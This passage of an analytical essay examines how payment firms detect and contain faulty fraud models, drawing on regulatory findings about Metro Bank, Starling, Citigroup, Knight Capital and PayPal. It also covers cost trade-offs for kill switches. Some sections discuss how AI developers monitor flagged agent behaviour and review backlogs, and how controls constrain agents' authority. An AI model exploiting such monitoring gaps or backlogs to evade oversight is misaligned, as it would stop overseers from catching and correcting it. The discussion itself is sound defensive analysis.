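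Each respondent chose one answer, so the results show which area they thought was weakest, not whether they thought it was weak. Someone at a bank with a well-tested kill switch would still count towards the 34% if the bank's other three areas were even stronger, and someone at a bank with no kill switch would count towards the 38% if its reporting worried them more. The true share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be higher or lower than 34%. Several respondents might also work for the same bank, and the question covered all AI, including systems unrelated to payments.

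Some later reports overstated the result. In a press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34.35% as people saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* then added the two percentages and presented the total as a share of banks, not bankers. Corporate Compliance Insights correctly reported that the figures referred to the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

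The survey still suggests that many senior bankers see stopping a model as a weak point, but it gives no reason. Two consultants whom American Banker interviewed suggest reasons from their own experience. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, says the hard part is having a rehearsed plan that settles who has authority, what triggers a shutdown and what the fallback is. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, says most institutions haven't defined what abnormal behaviour looks like, so nobody would use the switch until the damage was done. Both problems occur in the slow example, where the engineer doesn't recognise a 5% decline rate as serious and the model owner can't order the switch.

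### Measuring the whole wait

AI developers have the same problem when automatic monitors flag suspicious behaviour by AI agents faster than people can review it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers report their "time-to-review-and-patch", which is the total of the time from the agent's activity to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to mitigation.

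Their example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so the time from review to mitigation was 89% of the total. The slow payment example is similar. If review begins when the engineer acknowledges the alert, then detection took 15 minutes, review began 15 minutes later, and mitigation followed 65 hours and 20 minutes after that.

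Time-to-action, the measure used so far, starts at the alert, so it leaves out detection. Time-to-review-and-patch includes detection and is therefore closer to the period in which customers suffer harm. But its last lag combines triage, finding the owner, gathering evidence, getting authority to act and making the change. A payment firm that didn't divide the measure further would know that people were slow, but couldn't tell which of these steps had delayed them.

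A surge of flags lengthens the response time even if each review takes no longer. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company where people review about 50 a week, the rate Anthropic has reported. Clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, during which the agents could cause more damage and trigger more flags. The example probably overstates the delay because, as they acknowledge, reviewers could work faster in an emergency. Anthropic also uses automatic filtering to select those 50 cases, so its staff may be able to review more.

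A smaller surge could overwhelm the payment firm. The invented fault might trigger alerts from three general monitors and 100 customer segments. If the software failed to group them and one analyst spent half an hour on each, she would reach the last one after 51 hours. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat it as a warning that human review is under strain when the measure suddenly lengthens. A payment firm's managers could use the measure the same way, although the proposal is for AI developers and nobody has tested it at a bank.

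The measure can mislead during a surge because it counts a flag only after somebody has dealt with it. If the easy cases close first, the average can fall while the serious ones remain open. At noon on Sunday, the invented incident would be missing from that average, but a list of open incidents by age would show it at 42 hours and 20 minutes.

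## What do recorded incidents show about the delay?

In four real incidents that regulators investigated, most of the delay came before anyone in charge treated the problem as real. Containment then took between three and a half minutes and 95 days. In the invented slow example, by contrast, waiting for authority caused more than two-thirds of the harm.

Two of the four were failures of financial-crime checks at British banks. Metro Bank's money-laundering monitor never received tens of millions of transactions, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank. Starling Bank checked its customers against about 1% of the names on the UK sanctions list, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling. The other two happened in share trading. A trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary entered an order more than 7,000 times too large, for which the FCA and the PRA each issued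 the firm a *Final Notice* (2024) on the same day. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost control of its trading software in 2012, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

A fifth incident, at the online payment company PayPal in August 2025, is the only one that involved a fraud filter for live payments. Its public record is much weaker than those of the other four because it consists of press reports and short company statements.

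| Incident | Fault begins | First signal | First human awareness | Containment | Recovery | Longest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro Bank | 6 June 2016 | Rejected records, from the first day | By 2017 for the rejected records; 17 April 2019 for their main cause | 21 July 2019 | March 2022, end of the review of missed transactions | Finding the cause: 2 years 10 months |
| Starling Bank | 20 July 2017 | FCA letter, 11 March 2021 | 30 January 2023 | 10 February 2023 | 24 February 2023 for existing customers; later for past payments | Detection: 5 years 6 months |
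| Citigroup | 2 May 2022, 08:56 | 08:56 | 09:07 | 09:10:30 | New trading limits by 13 May 2022 | Noticing the error: about 10 minutes |
| Knight Capital | Faulty installation from 27 July 2012 | 1 August, 8:01 | About 9:30 | About 10:15 | Later, at a loss of over $460 million | Acting on the first signal: about 90 minutes |
| PayPal | Late in the week before 25 August 2025 | Suspicious direct debits that week | Unknown at PayPal; banks by 25 August | 25 August, when banks halted the debits | By about 27 August, according to PayPal | Probably the days before the banks acted |

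Time-to-action can't be calculated for Metro or Starling, because neither bank had a system alert to measure it from. Metro contained its fault 1,140 days after it began, and Starling took 2,031 days. At Citigroup, the cancellation came just under 14 minutes after the first monitoring alerts.

### Faults that nobody noticed

Starling's software was supposed to compare customers with everyone on the Consolidated List, the UK government's list of people and organisations under financial sanctions. Because of a wrong setting, it compared them with only 39 of the 3,088 names, those of individuals with UK citizenship or residence. The software kept running, so a monitor that checked only for errors and slow responses would not have detected the problem.

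Between 1 July 2022 and 30 January 2023, Starling's system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. When Starling corrected the setting and rescreened its 3.5 million active customers, it got about 48,000 alerts, or roughly 14 for every 1,000 customers. If alerts normally arrived independently at that rate, the chance of getting none from 1,000 customers would be about one in a million. This is a rough estimate because one customer can trigger several alerts. Still, seven months without any should have made somebody suspicious, but Starling kept no figures on alert volumes that would have shown the gap.

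The FCA had already come close to identifying the problem on 11 March 2021, when it told Starling by letter that the bank was screening customers only against listed people known to live in the UK or have links to it, contrary to the bank's own policy. Starling had accepted the risk that a sanctioned person might move to the UK unnoticed and open an account, but had given the regulator little explanation. The January 2023 review then classed the narrow screening as a misconfiguration. The FCA doesn't reconcile the two accounts. Perhaps nobody at Starling connected the letter with the setting, or perhaps staff had come to regard a fault as a deliberate choice. In the second case, Starling belongs with the firms that ignored a warning as well as those that missed a fault.

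Starling contained the problem quickly once the review had found the setting. It corrected and tested the setting in 11 days and finished screening its existing customers two weeks later. At least one sanctioned person had opened an account. Checking old payments took far longer, partly because Starling had been screening them with a tool designed for customers. The payment check covered nearly four million payments, produced 795,712 alerts and ended in September 2024.

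The fine of about £29 million also covers a separate failure. In September 2021, Starling agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts. Senior managers had different ideas about who was responsible for the restriction, and nobody had told the engineers changing the bank's systems about it. Starling Bank (2024) said it fully accepted the findings and apologised.

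Metro's fault was also a small technical mistake. Each night's work depended on matching customer, account and transaction records. When somebody opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record was dated one day ahead, but the program that collected records searched for a date one day behind, so it left the account record out. The monitor then rejected every transaction on that account, because it had no account record to attach them to, until something in the account record changed.

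This affected about 166,000 accounts and 46.7 million transactions worth £31.6 billion. With other rejected records, the total reached 60 million transactions, about 6% of everything the bank sent to the monitor. A bank would particularly want to check for money laundering in new accounts that move money on their first day.

Until December 2020, Metro did not routinely compare the number of records it sent to the monitor with the number the monitor accepted or rejected, a simple check that would have revealed the gap. It found the date error only by chance, while testing an upgrade to its main banking system.

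The law firm Hickman & Rose notes that the FCA also criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander within about three years of the Metro case, and that faulty data feeds were a recurring problem. The invented fault also starts with a data feed, but it shows up in the decline rate, whereas a payment that never reaches a monitor produces no decision to count.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

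Before April 2019, nobody at Metro knew about the date error, but many staff knew that the monitor was rejecting records, which they called "Bad Data". IT staff had expected this problem before the system went live in 2016, and in 2017 employees raised it with a senior member of the committee that oversaw financial crime.

On 18 January 2018, that committee agreed to review the problem and discuss it again in February. Somebody then removed the action from the final minutes, on the grounds that there was "no context" and the concern was unproven. The committee planned to return to the subject once people understood it better, but the minutes would have been the only reminder to find out more. The committee didn't discuss the rejected records again until the date error came to light fifteen months later.

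More junior staff kept trying. In a report finished by April 2018, they wrote that the monitor had rejected 12% of transactions in January and 10.8% in March. They also warned that nobody compared the two systems' records, so a record that the program failed to collect might "fail silently", which was almost exactly what was happening. In July, another committee ranked the problem fourth among its five main risks and asked a junior member to find out from a senior colleague who should be managing it. By August, that employee was moving to another team, so the committee stopped tracking the task.

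The senior managers did have some reason for doubt. The rejected records included the bank's own internal transfers, which needed no monitoring, so the number of missed customer transactions was unclear. A shorter paper for senior staff put the share of rejected transactions at 26%, more than twice the figure in the longer report. Although these discrepancies were a good reason to investigate, the managers waited because of them. If the date error affected the same number of transactions every day, about 22 million transactions went unmonitored between the January 2018 meeting and the fix.

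After Metro found the cause, it took 42 days to tell the FCA and 95 days to apply a fix. At the average rate, almost four million more transactions went unmonitored in those 95 days. The FCA doesn't explain why the fix took so long. The fix cut the number of rejected transactions from 1.35 million in July 2019 to 438 in August.

Carrying out the missed checks took much longer. Metro's monitor rejected any transaction with a past date, so the bank had to replicate the monitor's rules outside the system. A coding error in this exercise left out more than 1,400 customers. By the time the review ended in March 2022, it had produced 15,108 alerts and led to 153 reports of suspicious activity. The FCA fined Metro £16.7 million, after a 30% discount for settling.

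Citigroup's staff had too many warnings. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. Because a data feed was missing, the field that the trader used to check the order multiplied the quantity by minus one instead of by the price, so it showed the expected 58 million with a minus sign.

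At 08:56 a single pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. Some warnings marked limits that no trader could override, and those limits removed $248 billion of the order. The trader dismissed the other warnings with one click and confirmed the sale in a second box, which showed its value as $196 billion.

Within seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on a monitoring screen. The team that normally watched the screen had handed it over eight minutes earlier because of planned leave. The desk that took over usually handled orders from outside clients. As share prices fell, its staff phoned the firm's trading desks and read the news to find out why. They also answered clients' questions about the drop, but didn't connect it with the alerts. The FCA's account suggests that the covering staff had the absent team's screen but not its habits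 in monitoring it.

Another team monitored for signs of market disorder, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader's own check of the firm's positions at 09:07 ended the incident. The trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion, meaning that the firm would gain if prices rose, but the system showed a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then the firm had sold shares worth $1.4 billion, and a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. If sales had continued at the same average pace until the 09:31 email, the firm would have sold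 roughly another $2 billion.

Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. The PRA regarded the failure as more serious because the firm had received repeated warnings about its trading controls. In May 2018, the desk that later covered for the absent team missed an alert about a rejected order, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring tool didn't rank alerts by size, so staff dealt with them one after another. The firm's review at the time recommended ranking them.

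Knight had a warning before it suffered any loss. It had installed new trading software in stages from 27 July 2012, but a technician missed one of eight servers, leaving old code on it, and nobody checked the work. Between 8:01 on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the trading software and the error.

Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. They had almost an hour and a half to fix the server at little cost. This delay would have been the cheapest to avoid in the four cases. But the emails stand out only in hindsight. To judge whether somebody should have noticed them, we would need to know how many similar messages arrived on ordinary days.

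### A failure that people could see but not stop

When the market opened, the old code on Knight's eighth server kept sending orders without checking whether it had already filled them. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes.

This time senior staff noticed almost immediately that large positions were building up in an account that held trades the software couldn't match to customers' orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring program didn't display limits, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Trades from several sources went into the same account, so staff also couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible.

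Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while its software kept trading. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting the software when it behaved abnormally, or for guiding staff through a serious incident. Disconnecting the software might have been technically easy, but without a procedure, someone would have had to make that decision alone, during the crisis, for a system that normally handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares.

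Knight ended up with several billion dollars in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million on them, about $10 million for each minute of trading. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

Knight is the only one of the four official cases in which people knew about the harm while it was happening but had no way to stop it. At Citigroup, the trader who recognised the error could cancel the order, although it took several attempts. None of the four notices describes a firm that had a workable containment step ready and lost a weekend waiting for a committee to approve it. Such delays could still have happened, because regulators write these notices to establish that a firm broke a rule, and they can show that controls were weak without recording how long each approval took. Metro is the closest case to the invented firm, whose committee was slow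 to approve a remedy, but Metro's committee put off an investigation.

### When other firms have to stop the payments

When PayPal users pay an online shop, PayPal collects the money from their bank accounts by direct debit. Software filters out debits that look fraudulent. Late in the week before 25 August 2025, these filters failed completely or in large part, according to a report in the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, summarised in PaymentsJournal's *PayPal Disruption Leads to Fraud Surge at German Banks*. Unchecked debits then reached German banks.

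Banks noticed millions of suspicious debits and stopped them on Monday 25 August. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* lists Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank and DZ-Bank among the banks that reportedly did so. *PayPal glitch leads to banks blocking billions in direct debits* reports that the German savings banks' association confirmed the incident.

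The value of the debits that banks stopped is uncertain. The newspaper put it at more than €10 billion without saying where the figure came from, while an anonymous banking source gave Reuters a range, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. This value doesn't measure fraud, and many of the debits were presumably for ordinary purchases. PayPal described the incident as a temporary service interruption that affected certain transactions and said it had resolved the problem.

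These accounts leave out the times that matter most here: when PayPal's own monitoring detected the failure and when anyone there first knew about it. They also don't establish whether the company could have stopped sending debits itself. A weekend fell between the reported failure and the banks' response, as in the invented example, but that might be a coincidence.

When PayPal's filters let too many payments through, the problem spread to banks that couldn't repair the filters and had little hope of sorting millions of debits by hand. The banks could only refuse the debits in bulk, which contained the possible fraud but also delayed legitimate payments to shops. PayPal would probably have had a better way to separate good debits from bad ones if it had acted before the banks did.

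### Machine learning and the limits of the trading cases

The causes of the four official cases were mismatched dates, a wrong setting, a number in the wrong box and old code on a server, not learned models. PayPal's filters may well use machine learning, but heise online's *Paypal* attributes the failure to a "technical problem" that apparently put security systems out of action. This differs from a model that keeps working but makes bad predictions.

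The five cases are therefore better evidence about people and procedures than about models. Staff would probably need at least as long to diagnose a faulty model. Nobody could dispute that the mismatched dates were wrong once Metro's engineers had found them, but when a retrained model declines more payments, the fraud team and the engineers may disagree about whether it has a fault.

In trading, as in automated payments, software acts faster than people can follow, small mistakes multiply, and the staff who watch the screens may not be the ones who understand the system. A handover like the one at Citigroup could also happen at a payment firm.

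But trading errors are easier to see. A fixed limit can catch a $444 billion order because the amount is obviously wrong, whereas a declined payment of €50 looks like any other, and the fault shows only in the total number of declines. Trading firms also see the effect of a mistake in their own positions within minutes, which is how the Citigroup trader and Knight's managers realised that something was wrong. A payment firm that wrongly approves fraud may not find out for weeks.

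Knight and Citigroup, the two firms that responded quickly, were also losing millions of dollars a minute of their own money. The two slower firms weren't losing money. At one of them, Metro, the FCA identified no financial gain from the failings and little or no loss to consumers, so there was no sudden loss to make managers investigate. Four cases are too few to prove that losing money led to faster responses, especially as the trading errors were also more visible. If it did, payment firms may be slow to stop wrong declines, since most of the harm falls on shops and customers.

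### How long do payment outages last?

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has collected figures on a wider range of incidents. In early 2025, it asked nine banks and building societies how often and for how long IT failures had stopped customers from using their services. They reported at least 158 incidents between January 2023 and February 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025). The outages lasted at least 803 hours in total, or 33 days, as BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages* reports.

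That works out at about five hours per incident and 89 hours per bank. The average could come from many short failures and a few very long ones. In the total, an hour in which a few customers couldn't log in also counts the same as an hour in which nobody could pay.

The figures leave out two large incidents, both of which fell on a payday for many people. One was at Barclays, from 31 January to 2 February 2025. FIN's *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years* (2025) reports that 56% of online payments failed and that the bank expected to pay between £5 million and £7.5 million in compensation. The other incident affected several banks on 28 February.

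Problems at outside suppliers and planned system changes were the most common causes, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. Knight's failure also began with a planned change.

Five hours is far shorter than the years that Metro and Starling took, probably in large part because the failure was more visible. Customers complain at once if they can't pay. When Starling failed to screen people against most of the sanctions list, its customers had no reason to complain, and most could not have known.

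The Treasury Committee's measure counts only hours of downtime, so it would probably miss a fault like the invented one, in which customers could still use the service and 95% of payments went through. Yet the firm wrongly declined 1.42 million payments over the slow weekend, as many as it would have lost in a complete outage of about two hours, which the measure would have counted.

### Why the published cases are unusually bad

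Regulators publish detailed findings when a failure is serious enough to punish. A payment firm that notices a rise in declines and switches to fixed rules ten minutes later has no reason to publish an account of it, and a regulator has little reason to investigate. Long delays also make a penalty more likely. The FCA objected partly to how long the failure at Metro lasted, and one of its enforcement directors said the failings "went on for too long".

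A small invented calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose firms suffer 100 faults, of which 99 last one hour and one lasts 1,000 hours. The average length is

(99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000) / 100 ≈ 11 hours.

Now suppose that the chance of a published report is proportional to the fault's length. The average length of the published cases would then be

(99 × 1² + 1 × 1,000²) / (99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000) ≈ 910 hours.

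Anyone who read only the published reports would overestimate the average more than eightyfold. Real publication doesn't follow such a simple rule. Citigroup's failure lasted only 14 minutes but led to two long notices because of its size. Still, the example shows why the times in the table can't be used to estimate typical times.

The notices have other limits as sources. All three UK cases ended in settlements, and Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings, so no court tested these accounts. Records can also be incomplete. Many of the people who had worked on Metro's monitor had left by the time of the investigation, and the bank couldn't identify who had been responsible before January 2020 for checking that the monitor received all its data.

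Some faults are missing from the record because nobody has found them yet, which pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Metro found its error while testing something else, and Starling found its wrong setting in a review it could have scheduled for another year. Undetected faults like these may still be running at other firms, and they will last longer than anyone can measure today.

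## How can harm be stopped before the cause is known?

A payment firm can stop a faulty model from harming customers without knowing what is wrong with it, as long as another way to decide payments is ready. Knight Capital had nothing ready, so its staff searched for the cause while the losses grew. The speeds in this table are approximate and apply only if engineers built and tested each method in advance.

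| Method | Typical trigger | Speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model version | The fault began with a release | Seconds to minutes if the old version is still loaded | Misses newer kinds of fraud; repeats the fault if both versions use the same bad data |
| Switch to fixed rules | The scores look wrong, whatever the reason | Seconds to minutes | Misses subtle fraud and may refuse more honest customers |
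| Lower the value or volume limits | The model may be approving fraud, or an agent is acting too fast | Seconds if the limits are settings | Refuses large legitimate payments; does nothing about wrong declines |
| Hold payments for review | A small number of payments look doubtful | Seconds to start, hours to clear | Builds a queue; doesn't suit ten-second transfers |
| Isolate one segment or agent | The fault affects only part of the system | Minutes, if the firm can route that part separately | Leaves harm running if the fault is wider than it looks |
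| Use the full kill switch | Nobody can tell which decisions to trust | Seconds | Makes every payment depend on the fallback |

Most of these would fail in the invented example. Version 7.1 reads the same changed field, so it would make the same mistakes. Lower limits would lead to even more refused payments. If the firm held the payments the model would decline, ten a second would join the queue, and a team able to review 200 a day would have a full day's work after 20 seconds. The fault affects every segment, so acting on only some of them wouldn't be enough. The remaining option is the kill switch, with a fallback to fixed rules that don't use the field.

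If the model had started approving fraud instead, lowering the maximum payment value would be a good first step. This caps the loss on each fraudulent payment without anyone having to work out which payments are fraudulent. A volume limit, such as three payments an hour from one account, stops a thief from getting round the value limit with many small payments.

Isolation is the least disruptive method when a fault is confined to one segment. If only the segment with 60 payments a minute were affected, moving it to fixed rules would leave the other 99.5% of payments with a working model.

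A software agent is harder to isolate than a customer segment because it may have passed work and permissions to other agents. The firm might stop the first agent while a helper continues to send payments. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework from model risk staff at Barclays writing in their own names, proposes tracking each permission an agent passes on so that the firm can withdraw permissions while the agents are running.

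### Releasing a new model in stages

A staged release sends a small share of payments to a new model and increases the share if the results look normal. Suppose the invented firm releases a new version with the same fault, which adds three wrong declines to every 100 payments. In an hour, the version would wrongly decline 21,600 payments if it handled all the traffic, but only 216 if it handled 1%.

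Automatic rollback sends traffic back to the old version when the new one crosses a preset limit. It can compare the two versions over the same minutes, so changes in traffic through the day don't affect the comparison.

The CUSUM detector described earlier, limited to one false alarm a week, would need about 860 payments to find this fault in the 1% sample. That would take seven minutes, during which the new version would wrongly decline about 26 payments. On full traffic, the detector would need about 1,140 payments, because more payments mean more chances of a false alarm. Those payments would arrive in six seconds, and the new version would wrongly decline about 34 of them.

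So if detection and rollback are both automatic and immediate, staging hardly reduces the harm from this fault. It helps when either step is slower. For example, if an engineer takes twenty minutes to respond, the faulty version would wrongly decline 72 payments at 1% of traffic and 7,200 at full traffic.

Staging also limits the damage from faults that the detector can't see, but only if the firm waits long enough. An hour at 1% is enough to reveal a jump in declines, but missed fraud may take weeks to appear. Small segments also take longer to test. The segment with 60 payments a minute would send the new version about one payment every 100 seconds, so collecting 350 would take nearly ten hours.

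None of this would have prevented the fault on Friday at 17:40, because the firm released nothing that day. The firm could stage data changes in the same way, but only if it knew about them beforehand.

### Checks before the money moves

A firm can also check each payment against fixed limits just before executing it, whatever the model or agent has decided. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes putting such limits in a file that both people and software can read. Its retail banking example governs an AI agent that starts payments through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system.

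| Result | Conditions in the banking example |
|---|---|
| Allow | All of these: identity check passed, risk score below 0.70, device trust at least 0.5, no sanctions match, amount at most 2,000, payee not new |
| Send to a person | Any of these: risk score 0.70 or higher, new payee and amount at least 1,000, device trust below 0.5, location mismatch, payee's screening score from 0.6 up to 0.8 |
| Deny | Any of these: identity check not passed, sanctions match, payee's account flagged for moving stolen money, failed tampering check |

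A payment of £1,500 to a new payee would go to a person even if the agent were certain it was safe. But the rules in the table don't cover every case. A low-risk payment of £500 to a new payee meets none of the three sets of conditions, and neither does one of £3,000 to a known payee. A payment with a high risk score and a sanctions match meets two sets. Mavračić presents these rules as a selection, so the full card may cover these cases. A firm writing its own card needs a default for payments that match no rule, and it needs to apply the strictest rule when several match.

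Each exception to a card's rules must have a named approver, a reason and a time limit, which would help prevent an emergency workaround from becoming permanent. The banking card also lists failures that trigger an immediate review, such as a transfer to a sanctioned party or an override that two people didn't approve. However, it requires the firm to keep logs for only 90 days, and some fraud disputes arrive more than a year after the payment.

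These checks would do little about the invented fault. If the faulty model gave an honest payment a risk score of 0.8, the card would send it to a person, and the review team would soon have thousands of payments waiting. Checks that use the model's score inherit its errors, so limits on amounts, payees and identity are more useful as a second defence. Mavračić supports his proposal with worked examples and a validator. The validator checks whether a card is complete and consistent, but a card that passes can still contain a bad rule.

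Checking payments one at a time can also miss a pattern. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe an attacker who sends five transfers of $4,800 to the same account in half an hour. Each is below the $5,000 threshold for a second approval. In their worked example, a check on the whole sequence blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone. Their rule applies to three or more transfers that are each below the threshold but together reach it. The third transfer already meets this condition, so a firm applying the rule at every step could have stopped the attack after $9,600.

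Wang and colleagues also check sequences over time. In their example, a manager must approve an agent's bank transfer within 60 seconds, or the software reports a violation. The timer only detects a missing approval, so to prevent the loss, the firm must hold the transfer until the manager approves it. If the payment is instant, the manager must approve it before the agent submits the order.

The *MI9* framework had a high detection rate and few false alarms in tests on more than 1,000 synthetic scenarios. Language models generated the agents' behaviour, so the tests don't show how often the framework would interrupt real payments.

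### Controls that a program may only tighten

A program can act within seconds of an alert, but an attacker might trick it into weakening the firm's defences. Marín and Chaudhary therefore let their program, RiskGate, make its limits stricter or stop the system, while only a person may loosen them. If u is the list of current limits and lower values are stricter, the program may choose from

{u′ : u′ ≤ u} ∪ {STOP}.

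The program can keep every limit where it is, lower some of them, or stop. Because STOP is always available, the program always has a permitted step, though stopping won't necessarily do less harm than continuing.

They justify this rule by arguing that if the system blocks a legitimate action, a person can review and reverse the block, but money lost to fraud may be gone. This argument is good when an agent makes a few large transfers a day. It is weaker when a model wrongly declines 360 payments a minute, because nobody can review them all and a later approval doesn't help a customer who has already left the shop.

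In the invented example, the rule could make things worse. The program would detect the shift in scores and lower the threshold for declining payments, and the model would then decline payments from even more honest customers. Switching to fixed rules would let more payments through, so a program that measured strictness by the number of payments declined couldn't make that switch.

The firm can avoid this by applying the rule to the model's authority. A program may take decisions away from the model, but only a person may give them back. Switching to fixed rules then counts as tightening, even though more payments go through.

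de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues take this approach with AI agents. A violation can reduce an agent's authority immediately, but an increase needs documented human approval. Containment starts with closer monitoring and moves through reduced authority and isolation to a controlled shutdown.

A simulation illustrated containment with 200 credit-scoring components and two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, one of which had sparse credit records. Without containment, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When a program downgraded a tenth of the components and applied a correction each time the gap exceeded 5 points, the gap stayed at about 5.2. The program used the exact gap and acted without delay, which a real firm couldn't do.

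RiskGate itself exists as software, but Marín and Chaudhary report no measurements of how well it works. Their examples put assumed numbers through the formulas. Two details would also need attention before a payment firm used it:

- RiskGate's kill switch returns the system to cautious fixed thresholds, but while it is active the system also blocks every tool not classed as safe. If sending a payment isn't on the safe list, the switch amounts to declining everything.
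- The part of RiskGate that learns its thresholds loses two points for a false alarm and one for a missed problem. It would therefore learn to avoid false alarms, although the paper describes the design as preferring them to missed problems.

Tightening can also accumulate. After three false alarms in a weekend, the limits would be three steps stricter until someone loosened them on Monday. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their program can't correct its own excessive restrictions.

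### Limits on confidence and authority

Aldridge and Krawciw propose a kill switch that reacts to uncertainty in a fraud model's predictions. They don't want it to use the model's output score, because fraudsters can learn to manipulate that score. A shop's software may receive the score directly, and a fraudster can vary a payment many times to see which versions go through.

Their switch uses a signal from inside the model, such as how far a payment lies from those in the training data. The firm converts this into a confidence measure z, for which higher values mean more confidence. It then calculates the average μ and standard deviation σ of z over a period when the model was known to be working. The switch fires if

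z < μ − k × σ,

where k sets how unusual a payment must be. It then sends the payment to a person. Declining it automatically would bring back the wrong declines that the model was meant to reduce, and approving it would defeat the purpose of the check.

The number of reviews depends heavily on k. If z followed a bell curve and k were 3, about 0.135% of healthy payments would trigger the switch. At the invented firm, that is 16 payments a minute, enough to use up a team's 200 daily reviews in about 12 minutes. With k = 4, the switch would send about 550 healthy payments a day to review, and with k = 5, about five. Real data usually contain more extreme values than a bell curve, so the true numbers would probably be higher.

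A changed data field might well produce payments unlike the training data, so the switch could catch the invented fault, but it wouldn't catch a model that was wrong with high confidence. Fraudsters may also learn from the switch, since they can see which payments the firm holds. They change their methods within days or weeks, so Aldridge and Krawciw want firms to recalibrate often. But confirming that a recent period was healthy may also take days or weeks.

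The other proposal limits an agent's authority regardless of how confident the agent is. The agent may act alone only when an action's value v is at most κ, and the total value over a set period must stay below K. Larger actions go to a person. If the total reaches K, the agent must stop until someone has reviewed it.

Suppose an agent may release held payments of up to €100 each and no more than €10,000 an hour in total. If a fault makes it release one €50 payment every second, every payment is within the €100 limit, but the hourly limit stops the agent after 200 seconds. Without the hourly limit, it would release €180,000 in the first hour.

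The same idea could limit wrong declines. The invented model normally declines 1,200 payments in five minutes. If the firm capped declines at 1,800 in five minutes, the faulty model would reach the cap at 17:43, twelve minutes before the alert, but a real wave of fraud would also reach it.

The confidence switch and the authority limits are designs that Aldridge and Krawciw didn't test, even in simulation. The limits are simple enough that a firm could test them on its own past payments. Testing the confidence switch requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents its model from a supplier may not have.

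### Isn't switching off a fraud model itself an incident?

The fallback may miss fraud that the model would have caught, so an engineer who switches the model off because of a false alarm can cause harm. Leaving a faulty model on also causes harm, so the firm has to weigh the harm from each choice.

Suppose each wrong decline costs €5 and each missed fraud costs €95. Suppose also that a healthy model declines 14,400 payments an hour, of which 1,200 are fraudulent. The choices would then have roughly the following hourly costs compared with a healthy model.

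| Choice (invented example) | Extra cost an hour |
|---|---|
| Leave the faulty model on | €108,000 |
| Approve everything | €48,000, if fraudsters don't notice |
| Decline everything | €3.5 million |
| Fall back to fixed rules | €15,000 |

Approving everything looks better than leaving the fault running, because it lets through 1,200 frauds (€114,000) but avoids the healthy model's 13,200 wrong declines (€66,000). This advantage wouldn't last. Another 632 successful frauds an hour, fewer than one for every thousand payments, would cancel it, and fraudsters would have good reason to tell each other that every payment was being approved. EU law also requires payment firms to keep monitoring transactions for fraud.

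Declining every payment for two minutes would cost more than an hour of the fault. At these prices, refusing a whole group of payments makes sense only if more than 5% of them are fraudulent, which could be true of payments to one shop that criminals control.

The €15,000 for fixed rules is an assumption. It would cover about 158 extra missed frauds an hour, 3,000 extra wrong declines, or a mix of the two.

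If q is the probability that the alert reflects a real fault, leaving the model on costs q × €108,000 an hour on average. Switching costs €15,000 whether or not the alert is real. Switching is therefore cheaper whenever

q > 15,000 / 108,000 ≈ 14%.

The firm should switch to fixed rules even if six out of seven such alerts are false. The threshold is this low because the fault is large. If the decline rate had risen only from 2% to 2.2%, the fault would cost €7,200 an hour, and switching wouldn't pay even if the fault were certain. A narrower step or a quick repair would then be better.

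One-off costs also raise the threshold for switching. Suppose each switch costs €10,000 in staff time and disruption, and ten more minutes of checking would show whether the fault is real. Switching immediately is then worthwhile only if q exceeds about 45%, compared with 14% without the one-off cost.

More seriously, the calculation assumes that a false alert is harmless noise, but the extra declines might be an attack that the model is blocking correctly. If fixed rules would miss half of those 21,600 fraud attempts an hour, switching would cost about another €1 million an hour. Even if a real fault were the only other possible cause, an 8% chance of an attack would make switching a mistake.

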